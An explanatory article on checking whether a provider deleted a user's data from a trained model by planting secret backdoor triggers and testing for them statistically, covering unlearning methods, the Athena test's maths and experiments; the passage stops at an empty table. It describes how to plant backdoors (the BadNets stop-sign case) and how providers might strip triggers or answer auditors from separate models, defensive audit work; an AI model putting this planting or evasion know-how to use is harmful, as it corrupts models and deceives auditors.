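# Backdoor-based verification of data deletion under exact and approximate machine unlearning

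## Deleting training data from a model, and why users cannot see whether it happened

Backdoor-based verification of data deletion lets a person check whether a company has removed their data from a machine-learning model. Before handing over the data, the person secretly marks some of it with a pattern that a model will pick up in training. After asking for deletion, they query the model to see whether it still responds to the pattern. The method is used to check machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that specified training data no longer influence it. Companies can do this in several ways, and the value of the check depends heavily on which one they use.

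The usual setting is machine learning as a service. A provider collects samples, such as labelled photographs, from many users, trains one model on all of them and offers the model's predictions online. A user can then submit a deletion request for some of the samples they contributed, often all of them. Let $D$ be the full training set, $D_f$ the samples in the request, and $D_r = D \setminus D_f$ the remaining data. The user has only black-box access, which means they can send the model an input and read the output, which may be just one predicted label. They cannot see the training set or the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

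### Why erasing the stored record is not enough

Deleting a photograph from a disk does not change the parameters of a model already trained on it. A neural network starts with random parameters and adjusts them slightly after each small batch of samples. Each adjustment builds on the previous ones, so a sample that appears early affects all later steps. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) points out that no efficient method exists for measuring how much a single sample contributed to the final parameters, so the provider cannot simply subtract that contribution. Outsiders can sometimes detect a sample's remaining influence through membership inference, which means guessing from a model's outputs whether a given sample was in its training set.

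In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the right to erasure, lets people have an organisation delete their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when the organisation processed the data unlawfully. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates the national regulators, says this is one of the GDPR rights people exercise most. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports the results of a joint action in which 32 authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests.

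How far the right to erasure applies to a trained model depends on the model. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB took the view that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, and that regulators should judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model is not anonymous if someone could obtain information about identifiable people from it by means they are reasonably likely to use. If a provider trained a model on data unlawfully, a regulator can order it to erase part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate. The regulator may also consider whether retraining would fix the problem. The EDPB lists unlearning techniques among the voluntary safeguards that go beyond a provider's legal duties, but does not prescribe them for ordinary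 deletion requests.

None of this shows the user what the provider did. A provider could erase the stored file and send a confirmation without changing the model, and the user would see the same predictions as before. Even inspecting the parameters would not show whether the data had been removed. Bourtoule and colleagues noted that training is so random that the same data may produce different parameters, and different data may produce the same ones. The provider also has a motive not to retrain the model, because retraining is expensive. In *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of verification methods, Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) warned that providers might publish only the test results that suggest compliance. No test of a model can show that a company kept no copy of a file, so Sommer, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Athena*, used "deletion" to mean exclusion from the model's training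 and did not address physical storage.

### Exact unlearning

Exact unlearning produces the model that training without the deleted data would have produced. Because training is random, this means matching a probability distribution over models, not a single model. Let $A$ be the training procedure and $U$ the unlearning procedure, which takes the trained model, the full dataset $D$ and the samples to delete $D_f$. Unlearning is exact when $U(A(D), D, D_f)$ has the same distribution as $A(D_r)$, where $D_r$ is the remaining data.

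Full retraining meets this definition by construction, because no deleted sample is used to train the new model. The provider removes $D_f$ from the training set, discards the old parameters, trains a new model from random initialization on $D_r$ with the original procedure and settings, and deploys it. The drawback is that deleting even one photograph requires training the whole model again.

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) to reduce the computation needed for retraining. The provider has to adopt it before training begins. The provider splits the training set into shards and trains one sub-model on each, with no exchange of information between them. To answer a query, the provider runs it through every sub-model and returns the label that the most sub-models predict. Each sample can influence only the sub-model for its own shard,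 so after a deletion request the provider retrains only that sub-model.

Suppose a provider has 50,000 samples in five shards of 10,000, and a user asks it to delete a sample that is in shard 3. Full retraining would use all 49,999 remaining samples, while SISA retrains only on the 9,999 left in shard 3. This takes about a fifth of the work, because training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples.

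Slicing can further reduce retraining. Suppose the provider divides each shard into four slices. It trains the sub-model on slice 1, continues on slices 1 and 2, and so on until it has included all four, saving the parameters after each stage. If each stage makes the same number of passes over its data, the stages take 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of computation, or ten in total. If the deleted sample is in slice 4, the provider reloads the parameters saved after stage 3 and repeats only the last stage, which takes four units. If the sample is in slice 1, every saved version depends on it, so the provider has to repeat all ten units.

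The saving from sharding shrinks quickly when a request covers more than one sample. If the provider spread the samples over the five shards at random, $k$ deleted samples fall into $5(1 - 0.8^k)$ different shards on average:

| Samples deleted together | Shards to retrain (average) | Cost relative to full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 36% |
| 5 | 3.4 | 67% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 89% |
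| 20 | 4.9 | 99% |

Deleting one user's few dozen photographs would thus require close to a full retraining, unless the provider had kept each user's samples in one shard. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) lists simultaneous requests across several shards as one of SISA's main limitations.

Sharding can also reduce accuracy, because each sub-model trains on less data. Bourtoule and colleagues tested 20 shards of 50 slices each. On Purchase, a relatively simple dataset, they handled 8 requests 4.63 times faster than by full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, they handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true label is among the model's five best guesses, fell by 19.45 points, though starting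 from a pretrained model cut the loss to about two points. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) builds on the scheme to remove whole classes from an image classifier.

### Approximate unlearning

Approximate unlearning avoids retraining by adjusting the parameters of the provider's existing model so that it resembles a retrained one. Exact unlearning treats every sample in a deletion request alike, but this adjustment may work on some samples and have little effect on others.

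**Hessian and influence updates** estimate what a deleted sample did to the parameters and reverse it. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, worked this out for linear models such as logistic regression. Training ends at parameters $w^*$ where the loss, the measure of the model's errors, is lowest and the gradients of all the samples cancel out. Take one sample away, and its gradient $\Delta$ (including its share of the penalty on large parameters) is missing from the sum. The lowest point for the remaining data now lies somewhere else. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on $D_r$, describes how the loss curves around $w^*$ and so roughly how far the lowest point has moved:

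$$w^- = w^* + H^{-1}\Delta$$

In least-squares regression, where the loss is exactly quadratic, this single Newton step gives the retrained solution exactly. For other losses it leaves a small error. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) found that in high-dimensional problems, deleting even one sample takes at least two steps if the model is to keep its accuracy. For a network with a million parameters, $H$ would have a trillion entries, so deep learning methods use rough substitutes for it.

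**Variational Bayesian unlearning (VBU)** applies to models that hold a probability distribution over parameter values, the posterior, in place of one fixed setting. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, started from Bayes' rule, which implies that

$$p(\theta \mid D_r) \propto \frac{p(\theta \mid D)}{p(D_f \mid \theta)}$$

if the deleted and remaining data are independent given the parameters $\theta$. Dividing the old posterior by the likelihood of the deleted samples gives the posterior that retraining would give. For most models nobody can compute this directly, so the provider searches for a distribution $q$ that minimises

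$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(D_f \mid \theta)] + \mathrm{KL}[\,q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid D)\,]$$

The first term falls as $q$ shifts towards parameters that make the deleted samples less probable. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ has moved from the old posterior, and it limits how much the model loses of what it learned from everyone else's data. The provider needs only the old posterior and the deleted samples, so the method takes little computation.

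In practice the old posterior is itself an approximation, and it is least reliable at parameter values it gives low probability. One remedy Nguyen and colleagues proposed is to switch off unlearning at those values. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* (2022) raises the more basic objection that when the calculation starts from an approximate posterior, the provider has no assurance that the calculation's target is close to the retrained posterior.

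**Gradient ascent and fine-tuning** reuse ordinary training. Training lowers the loss by moving the parameters against its gradient. Gradient ascent moves them the other way on the deleted samples,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \nabla L(\theta; D_f),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, so that the model gets worse on $D_f$. With too many steps it gets worse on everything. Fine-tuning continues normal training on $D_r$ alone, in the hope that the influence of the deleted samples fades. Some methods alternate between the two. They are easy to run on large networks, but they come without any proof of how close the result is to a retrained model.

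### Certified unlearning

Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with such a proof. The definition, which Guo and colleagues adapted from differential privacy (a standard for limiting what an algorithm's output reveals about any one record), has two parameters, ε and δ. For every set $T$ of possible models, both of these must hold:

$$\Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[A(D_r) \in T] + \delta$$

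$$\Pr[A(D_r) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[U(A(D), D, D_f) \in T] + \delta$$

For any property a model might have, the chance that the unlearned model has it is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the chance that a retrained model has it, plus δ, and the same holds with the two models swapped. For example, if a test for leftover data flags 5% of retrained models, then with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001 it can flag at most 5.6% of unlearned models. When both parameters are zero, the unlearning is exact.

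A model can still reveal that a deleted sample was used in training even if its parameters are close to those of a retrained model. Guo and colleagues gave the example of a linear model in which one weight is zero unless a particular sample was in the training set. An update that shrinks this weight almost to zero puts the parameters very near the retrained ones, but the nonzero weight still shows that the sample was there. Their method therefore adds a random term to the loss during the original training, large enough to hide any trace of the sample that remains after the Newton step.

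Most certificates require a convex loss, which deep networks do not have, and only a few recent methods avoid this requirement. The proof seems to matter in practice. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, used membership inference to compute lower bounds on ε for several methods. The bounds were very small for certified methods, but often exceeded 50 for Hessian-based updates, gradient ascent and fine-tuning without certificates. At ε = 50 the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is above $10^{21}$, so the inequality rules out practically nothing.

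A certificate describes an algorithm, but a user cannot tell from outside whether the provider ran it. SISA has the same weakness because its guarantee depends on the provider implementing it correctly, and Bourtoule and colleagues assumed an honest provider. A user who does not want to assume the provider is honest needs a trace of their data that shows up in the model's answers.

### Backdoors

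A backdoor can supply that trace. It is a link, learned in training, between a secret pattern (the trigger) and an output chosen in advance (the target label). Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built one into a road-sign detector. They added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to training photographs of stop signs, changed the labels to "speed limit" and trained the network on these together with the ordinary photographs. The network then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on unaltered photographs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

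Gu and colleagues studied backdoors as an attack because many people who use large networks download a finished model or pay a cloud company to train one. A malicious trainer could add a backdoor, and a customer who tested the network on their own photographs would find nothing wrong because the photographs would not contain the trigger. A self-driving car with such a network might then fail to stop at a stop sign with a trigger sticker on it.

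To check deletion, the user plants a backdoor by adding a trigger and the target label to some of their samples before giving them to the provider, who trains the model. These are the backdoored samples, and the unaltered ones, whose deletion the user cares about, are the genuine samples. The properties that make a backdoor dangerous also make it useful here, since it barely affects the model's ordinary predictions and a user who sees only predicted labels can still test for it. Sommer and colleagues turned this label-only check into a statistical test.

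## How planted triggers become a statistical test of deletion

A single query with the trigger is weak evidence of whether the data was deleted. A model trained on the trigger sometimes misses it, and a model that never encountered it sometimes returns the target label anyway, for instance because the photograph really belongs to that class. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats the check as a hypothesis test. The user sends many queries with the trigger, counts how often the target label comes back, and tests whether the count fits a model trained with their data or one trained without it. The extended version appeared in 2022 as *Athena*. Xue and colleagues class the method as an "active fingerprint" method, meaning that someone alters the data before training so that the model carries a recognisable mark.

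### Planting, requesting and querying

In the first phase, before training, the user picks a trigger and a target label at random and keeps both secret. For small images, the trigger is four pixels set to a fixed value. For news articles, it is four words drawn from the whole vocabulary, which replace four of the last fifteen words. The user backdoors some of their samples (half in the main experiments) and submits them to the provider with the unmodified ones. There are about 15.6 billion ways to choose four pixels from a 28 by 28 image, so the provider has little chance of guessing the trigger.

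In the second phase the user asks the provider to delete all their samples. The request looks like anyone else's.

In the third phase, the user adds the trigger to $n$ fresh samples, submits them to the model and counts how many receive the target label. In the experiments, the model had not trained on these samples, so a high count meant that it had learned the trigger rather than just memorised particular pictures. The user therefore has to keep some samples back or find new ones of the same kind.

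Only users who want to check deletion need to plant triggers and test for them. Sommer and colleagues call these users "privacy enthusiasts" and set their share at 5% of users in most experiments. Everyone else uploads data and requests deletion as before, and the provider does not have to cooperate or change its software. Sommer and colleagues suggest that the US Federal Trade Commission could recruit such users and give them software to check a company such as Clearview AI, which runs a face recognition system.

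### What the user must control, and why queries must be anonymous

The method applies only if the user controls their own data, including the labels, before the provider receives it. The user also needs enough samples for the model to learn the trigger, which Sommer and colleagues estimate to be at least a few tens. The user needs only predicted labels from the model. Unlike some forms of membership inference, the trigger test does not require the user to train imitation models on similar data, know the provider's architecture, or have comparable computing power.

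The provider must not be able to tell who is querying the model. Sommer and colleagues give the example of a provider that keeps a separate model for each user, trained on everything except that user's data. It could answer the user's queries from this model and everyone else's from a model trained on all the data. The user would see the trigger fail and conclude that the provider had deleted their data, although the public model still depended on it. Training a model per user would take a lot of computation, but a provider that recognised the user could get the same effect with little computation by answering from a model that predates their upload.

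An anonymous network such as Tor can hide where a query comes from, but it does not help if the service requires a login. In that case, users checking the same provider can cooperate, which also makes it harder to link a query to the person who requested deletion.

### Two hypotheses and two kinds of error

The null hypothesis $H_0$ is that the provider deleted the user's data. The alternative $H_1$ is that it kept them. The user can go wrong in two ways:

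$$\alpha = \Pr[\text{user concludes "kept"} \mid H_0], \qquad \beta = \Pr[\text{user concludes "deleted"} \mid H_1]$$

The test has probability $\alpha$ of falsely accusing a provider that complied and probability $\beta$ of missing a non-deletion. With a fixed number of queries, lowering one probability raises the other. Verifiers usually fix an acceptable $\alpha$ and then find the smallest achievable $\beta$, which gives priority to protecting honest providers.

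The power of the test, $1-\beta$, is the probability of catching a provider that kept the data. Sommer and colleagues write it as $\rho$ and call it the "deletion confidence". They describe a high value in one place as confidence that the provider deleted the data, and in another as confidence that it did not. Neither description is strictly correct, because $\beta$ is calculated on the assumption that the data were kept. The probability that a provider with a clean result complied also depends on how common non-compliance is, as the first worked example below shows.

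Two trigger success rates determine how well the test can work. Each query with the trigger returns the target label with probability $p$ if the provider kept the data and $q$ if it deleted them. A good trigger has a high $p$ and a low $q$. The calculation depends on the verification method only through these two numbers, so it works for any check in which each query yields a yes or a no. The number of target labels returned is direct evidence only about the backdoored samples. As *SMS* (2025) notes, backdoor tests provide evidence about the genuine samples only if the provider retrained the model without either set.

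### Estimating p and q

Nobody tells the user what $p$ and $q$ are, but they can measure both.

To estimate $p$, the user queries the model with inputs containing the trigger after training and before requesting deletion. The model should have been trained on the user's data by this point, so the share of these queries that return the target label gives the estimate $\hat p$. If $\hat p$ is close to chance, either the model did not learn the trigger or the provider never trained on the data. In both cases the test cannot work, and the user finds this out before relying on it.

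A user can estimate $q$ in two ways. If a model is already online before they hand over any data, they can test their trigger on it, though that model may differ from the one in use later. Otherwise, they can make up a second trigger, never plant it, and query the current model with it. Because the model has not trained on the second trigger, that trigger's success rate $\hat q$ should resemble the real trigger's after deletion, though the match may be imperfect because the two patterns differ.

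With ten equally common classes, $q$ should be near 10%, because a model that ignores the trigger will still give the target label to the photographs that belong to that class, and to a few others by mistake.

Providers often continue training on new data, which can weaken a backdoor. A user who measured $p$ a year earlier might then mistake this weakening for deletion, so Sommer and colleagues recommend estimating both rates close to the deletion request.

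### From single queries to Theorem 1

Suppose each query succeeds, meaning that it returns the target label, with the same probability $r$, and that the queries are independent. One particular sequence of results with $k$ successes and $n-k$ failures has probability $r^k(1-r)^{n-k}$. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ such sequences, so the number of successes $X$ follows a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr[X = k] = \binom{n}{k} r^k (1-r)^{n-k}$$

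The count has the distribution with $r = q$ if the provider deleted the data and with $r = p$ if the provider kept it. The measured success rate $X/n$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$, so quadrupling the number of queries halves the spread. As $n$ grows, the two distributions of $X/n$ narrow around $q$ and $p$ and overlap less.

The user now needs a cut-off $c$. They accept that the provider deleted the data if $X \le c$, and conclude that it kept them if $X > c$. (The paper expresses the threshold as a success rate $t$, which amounts to the same thing with $t = c/n$.) A false accusation happens when a model trained without the data produces more than $c$ successes. To keep the probability of this within $\alpha$, the counts up to $c$ must have a combined probability of at least $1-\alpha$ under $q$. A larger cut-off than necessary would only increase $\beta$, so the best choice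 is the smallest one that qualifies:

$$c = \min\left\{k : \sum_{l=0}^{k} \binom{n}{l} q^l (1-q)^{n-l} \ge 1-\alpha\right\}$$

A missed non-deletion happens when a model trained with the data produces $c$ successes or fewer. This gives Theorem 1, the central formula of the paper:

$$\rho = 1 - \beta = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Both versions of the paper print a different condition for the cut-off, which adds up the terms for every $k$ whose cumulative probability under $q$ is *at most* $1-\alpha$. Unless some cumulative probability equals $1-\alpha$ exactly, this stops one count too early and lets the false accusation rate exceed the chosen limit.

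The printed rule looks like a slip in notation, because the proof in the appendix defines the false accusation rate as the probability of exceeding the threshold, and keeping that probability within $\alpha$ requires the rule given here. The values of $\beta$ that Sommer and colleagues report for the image datasets CIFAR-10, EMNIST and ImageNet also fit this rule and not the printed one. In *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers*, Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues (2026) use an equivalent rule to test whether someone has copied a model. They find the smallest number of matches that an unrelated model would reach with probability below $\alpha$, which is one more than $c$.

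### A test with five queries

This example uses Sommer and colleagues' illustrative values for the threshold, $n = 5$, $q = 0.1$ and $p = 0.8$, and assumes that the user tolerates a false accusation rate of $\alpha = 0.01$.

| Successes | Probability if deleted | This many or fewer, if deleted | Probability if kept | This many or fewer, if kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59049 | 0.59049 | 0.00032 | 0.00032 |
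| 1 | 0.32805 | 0.91854 | 0.00640 | 0.00672 |
| 2 | 0.07290 | 0.99144 | 0.05120 | 0.05792 |
| 3 | 0.00810 | 0.99954 | 0.20480 | 0.26272 |
| 4 | 0.00045 | 0.99999 | 0.40960 | 0.67232 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 1.00000 | 0.32768 | 1.00000 |

The third column first reaches 0.99 at two successes, so the user accepts deletion at two or fewer successes and accuses the provider at three or more. The actual false accusation rate is $1 - 0.99144$, or about 0.0086, which is within the limit. The last column gives $\beta \approx 0.058$, so a provider that kept the data escapes detection about once in 17 tests.

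Under the printed inequality, the user would accept deletion only with zero or one success. This would make $\beta$ much lower, at 0.0067, but raise the false accusation rate to 0.081, eight times the limit.

The probability that a provider kept the data despite passing the test is not $\beta$, because it also depends on how many providers ignore deletion requests. In this example, if half of all providers ignore them, about 5.5% of those that pass kept the data. If nine in ten ignore them, the figure rises to about 34% with the same test.

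Adding a sixth query raises $\beta$ from 0.058 to 0.099. With $n = 6$, the probability of two successes or fewer is only 0.984 if the data were deleted, so the cut-off has to rise to three. Sommer and colleagues point out such jumps in their plots. They occur because the number of successes is always whole, so all of the probability of a given count must fall on one side of the cut-off or the other. Overall, $\beta$ still falls steeply as queries are added. With ten queries the cut-off is four and $\beta$ is 0.0064, and with twenty the cut-off is six and $\beta$ is about two in a million.

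### Thirty queries on CIFAR-10

Sommer and colleagues divided CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, among 500 simulated users. They measured average trigger success rates of $p = 95.67\%$ for users whose data were in the training set and $q = 7.75\%$ for users whose data were not. They set $n = 30$ and $\alpha = 0.001$.

If the provider deleted the data, the user should expect two or three successes in 30 queries. The probability of seven or fewer is 0.9984, which falls just short of the required 0.999. The probability of eight or fewer is 0.9997. The cut-off is therefore eight, and the actual false accusation rate is about 0.0003.

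If the provider kept the data, the user should expect 28 or 29 successes. To escape detection, the model would have to miss the trigger at least 22 times out of 30, when it misses on average about 4% of the time. Nearly all of this probability comes from the case of exactly eight successes:

$$\binom{30}{8} \times 0.9567^{8} \times 0.0433^{22} \approx 4 \times 10^{-24}$$

This agrees with the paper's value of $4.1 \times 10^{-24}$. The printed inequality implies a cut-off of seven, which would give a value about sixty times smaller and a false accusation rate of 0.0016, above the limit of 0.001.

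### Allowing for rough estimates

That calculation treats $p$ and $q$ as known. The researchers could estimate them precisely by averaging over many users, but a single user with a few dozen queries has only rough estimates. Sommer and colleagues recommend that the user cautiously assume a lower $p$ and a higher $q$ than measured. This brings the two distributions closer together, so the true power should be at least as high as the calculated one. Alternatively, they suggest starting with a prior distribution for each rate, updating it with the measurements and averaging the power over the result.

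They do not prescribe a particular bound. One standard choice is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest value of $q$ that would still produce a count as low as the observed one with some small probability, such as 5%. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which tests whether a language model carries a planted fingerprint, uses it in a similar situation. The fingerprint detector raised no false alarms on the calibration data, but setting the false alarm rate to zero would have ignored the small sample size. Similarly, if an unused trigger fails 30 times out of 30, the 95% upper bound on $q$ is still 9.5%.

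Suppose a user sees 30 successes in 30 queries with the real trigger before the deletion request, and two in 30 with an unused one. The raw estimates are 100% and 6.7%, and the 95% bounds are $p \ge 90.5\%$ and $q \le 19.5\%$. With these bounds and $\alpha = 0.001$, the cut-off rises from eight to thirteen, and $\beta$ becomes about $1.5 \times 10^{-10}$, which is about 10¹³ times larger than the CIFAR-10 figure but still negligible. The false accusation rate is less secure, because a 95% bound on $q$ can be wrong up to 5% of the time, far more than 0.1%. A user who wants the limit on $\alpha$ to hold strictly needs a stricter bound on $q$, which requires more queries with unused triggers.

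More queries do not solve every problem with estimating $q$, however. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) examined people's attempts to prove that a company had trained on their data. The false accusation rate of such a proof is defined over many training runs without the data in question, but an outsider sees only one model. They imagine a sample that models trained without it treat as familiar half the time, while every other unseen sample is treated as unfamiliar. Tests on the other samples would give an estimated false accusation rate of zero, when the true rate is one half. Likewise, a model may respond normally to an unused trigger but happen to react strongly to the user's real one.

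In their remedy, the user lists $N$ candidate triggers and picks one at random to plant. After the deletion request, the user measures the success rates of all $N$. If the provider trained the current model without any influence from the user's choice, the planted trigger is no more likely than any other to have the highest success rate, so the probability that it beats all the rest is at most $1/N$. This bound holds regardless of how the model responds to the triggers. However, a false accusation rate of 0.001 requires 1,000 candidates, which at 30 queries each means 30,000 queries instead of the 30 needed to test one trigger.

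### What so small a β assumes

A probability of $4 \times 10^{-24}$ is far too small to confirm directly by experiment. It comes entirely from the binomial formula and is only as reliable as two assumptions behind that formula.

The first is that the queries are independent. In one sense this is reasonable, because if the user picks the test photographs at random, the result for one tells them nothing about the next once they know the model's success rate for that trigger. But all 30 queries use the same trigger and the same target label and go to the same model. If something about that model makes the trigger unusually weak or strong, it shifts all 30 results together. Extra queries then measure the unusual rate more precisely without correcting for it. If the rate varies from case to case with variance $v$ around an average $r$, the variance of the count is

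$$n\,r(1-r) + n(n-1)\,v$$

and the second term, which the binomial formula leaves out, grows with the square of $n$.

Other tests avoid part of this problem by design. *Data Taggants* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) proposes a way for the owner of an image dataset to find out who has trained on it, using several secret patterns, each with a randomly drawn label. A model that never trained on the dataset cannot match random labels better than chance, whatever its biases, so with $C$ classes each match has probability $1/C$ and the owner does not have to estimate $q$.

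Poursiami and colleagues tested this using 50 patterns with random labels, running 36,000 trials per dataset on models that had never trained on those patterns. For ten classes and a nominal 1% limit on false alarms, the rule required 11 matches, for which the binomial formula predicts a false alarm rate of 0.935%. They observed 0.925% on one dataset and 0.966% on another. These results support the formula for many patterns with separate random labels, but they do not apply to Athena's single trigger and label. An Athena user could plant several triggers in the same way, though each would then appear in fewer training samples and the model might learn it less reliably.

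The second assumption is that one value of $p$ applies to every user. The 95.67% for CIFAR-10 is an average, and some users may have much weaker triggers. For a user whose trigger works only half the time, the probability of eight or fewer successes in 30 is about 0.8%. If just one user in a thousand were like this, the rate of missed non-deletion across all users would be at least $8 \times 10^{-6}$, about $10^{18}$ times the figure in the paper, while the average $p$ would barely change. Users can protect themselves by calculating $\beta$ from their own $\hat p$ instead of the average. They cannot measure their own $q$ directly, because they cannot test their trigger on a model retrained without it until the provider has deleted their data. Sommer and colleagues did find a few users whose triggers still worked in models that had never trained on them.

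## What experiments show when deletion means training without the data

Sommer and colleagues tested Athena without deleting anyone's data from a trained model. On five of their six datasets, they set aside 20% of the simulated users and trained a model on the other 80%. The excluded users represented people whose deletion requests the provider had honoured, and the rest represented people whose requests it had ignored. Removing one user at a time and retraining the model each time would have been a more direct test, but it required too much computation. On ImageNet, they trained on all the users and measured $q$ with new triggers that nobody had planted.

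Deletion in these experiments meant training a model without the user's data, so it was exact by construction and involved no unlearning algorithm. The results apply to a provider that either retrains from scratch without the user's data or ignores the deletion request completely.

### Average results on six datasets

Sommer and colleagues used datasets of handwritten digits, photographs and text. They trained a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a convolutional network (CNN), residual networks (ResNet) and, for text, long short-term memory networks (LSTM), which read words in order. In the main experiments, 5% of users planted triggers, each in half of their samples. On CIFAR-10, about 20 users each backdoored 48 photographs in a training set of 38,400. The table gives $\beta$, calculated with Theorem 1 from the average $p$ and $q$, for 30 queries and a false accusation rate of $\alpha = 0.001$.

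| Dataset | Content | Network | $p$ | $q$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | Digits, 10 classes | MLP | 95.60% | 10.98% | 3.2 × 10⁻²² |
| FEMNIST | Digits grouped by writer, 10 classes | CNN | 99.98% | 8.48% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷⁷ |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | ResNet | 95.67% | 7.75% | 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | ResNet | 93.87% | 0.08% | 2.0 × 10⁻³⁴ |
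| AG News | News articles, 4 classes | LSTM | 95.64% | 26.49% | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 20News | Newsgroup messages, 20 classes | LSTM | 75.43% | 4.54% | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

On every dataset, $q$ is close to the rate from random guessing, which is 25% with four classes and 0.1% with 1,000. The two text datasets have the largest $\beta$, 20News because the model learns the trigger less reliably, and AG News because a quarter of the articles would receive the target label anyway, even though the trigger works well.

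The triggers cost the provider little. Accuracy on ordinary test samples fell by at most 0.6 percentage points, and on 20News it rose slightly.

The test also works when only one user plants a trigger, provided they plant enough samples. On EMNIST, a user with 50 backdoored training samples got a trigger success rate of 48.3% and a $\beta$ of 0.03. With 100 samples, the success rate was 77.5% and $\beta$ fell to 4.1 × 10⁻⁸.

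Sommer and colleagues compared these results with membership inference on unaltered samples. Their version guesses that a sample was in the training set if the model's confidence in its prediction exceeds a threshold. The share of training samples it guesses correctly serves as $p$, and the share of other samples it guesses wrongly serves as $q$. With 30 queries and $\alpha = 0.001$, this test missed non-deletion 71.5% of the time on 20News and at least 94.9% of the time on the other five datasets. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.1 lowered the miss rate to 3% on 20News and 15.6% on CIFAR-10, but only to 84.9% on EMNIST. The EMNIST model is almost as accurate on new digits as on its training data, so its confidence is a poor indicator of which digits it trained on.

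### Providers that try to remove the trigger

A provider might keep the data and try to erase any backdoors from the model. Sommer and colleagues tested three defences against this kind of planting on CIFAR-10:

- Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the model return a given label. It treats this change as a likely trigger and fine-tunes the model to give the correct label when the change is present.
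- Neural Attention Distillation fine-tunes a copy of the model on a few clean samples, then trains the original to match the copy's internal activity.
- SPECTRE looks for training samples that the model represents in an unusual way, discards them and trains again on the rest.

Neural Cleanse reduced $p$ from 95.67% to 75.90%, Neural Attention Distillation to 74.94% and SPECTRE to 59.41%. Even against SPECTRE, 30 queries gave a calculated $\beta$ of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴. The defences became less effective as more users planted triggers. Ordinary further training weakened the triggers less than the defences did. Four passes over 3,840 new photographs, a tenth as many as in the original training set, lowered $p$ only slightly.

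Differentially private training, which usually caps each sample's gradient and adds noise, is harder to overcome. On EMNIST with a privacy parameter of ε = 2, when ten users planted the same trigger together, its success rate was 10.8%, which is about chance. The rate rose to 51.7% with thirty users and 87.7% with fifty. A lone user would have no working test against such a provider, but could tell this from a low $\hat p$. Private training also reduces accuracy, which discourages providers from using it just to avoid detection.

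*TruVRF* (2024), which proposes a different way to verify unlearning, argues that defences applied during training should remove the backdoor and make the check fail. SPECTRE, one such defence, did not remove enough of the backdoored samples to make the check fail. Better defences may succeed, and Sommer and colleagues accept that a perfect one would defeat their method.

### Colliding triggers and the miss rate for one user

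These values of $\beta$ describe a user whose trigger succeeds at exactly the average rates. When Sommer and colleagues instead sampled from the rates of individual users, the probability that one CIFAR-10 user would fail to detect that their data had not been deleted was 3.8%, about 10²² times the value calculated from the averages.

The difference seems to come mainly from $q$. Almost every planted trigger worked close to 100% of the time, but a few also worked in models that had never trained on them. Sommer and colleagues think these triggers worked because they resembled ones that other users had planted with the same target label. Image networks learn to treat slightly shifted or rotated pictures alike, which may lead them to treat similar triggers alike.

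For EMNIST, the researchers define a collision as two triggers that share at least three of their four pixels. Two random triggers collide about once in five million times. With only about 50 users planting triggers, such overlaps would almost never happen, and the users involved would also need to have the same target label. If collisions are the right explanation, the networks must respond to much looser similarities than this definition covers, and there are far fewer usable triggers than possible pixel combinations.

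A collision can also lead a user to accuse an honest provider, because the trigger still works after the provider has retrained without the user's data. A user can sometimes avoid this by testing the trigger on the provider's model before submitting samples, and choosing another if it already works. Sommer and colleagues also suggest planting several triggers with different target labels and judging by the one with the lowest success rate.

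Their main remedy is for users to pool their results. The users average their measured values of $p$ and $q$, calculate $\beta$ from the averages and all their queries together, and conclude that the provider kept the data if $\beta$ is below 0.001. One user with a collision then has less effect on the verdict. The table shows how often the test missed non-deletion when each user sent 30 queries:

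| Users pooled | EMNIST | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | AG News | 20News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
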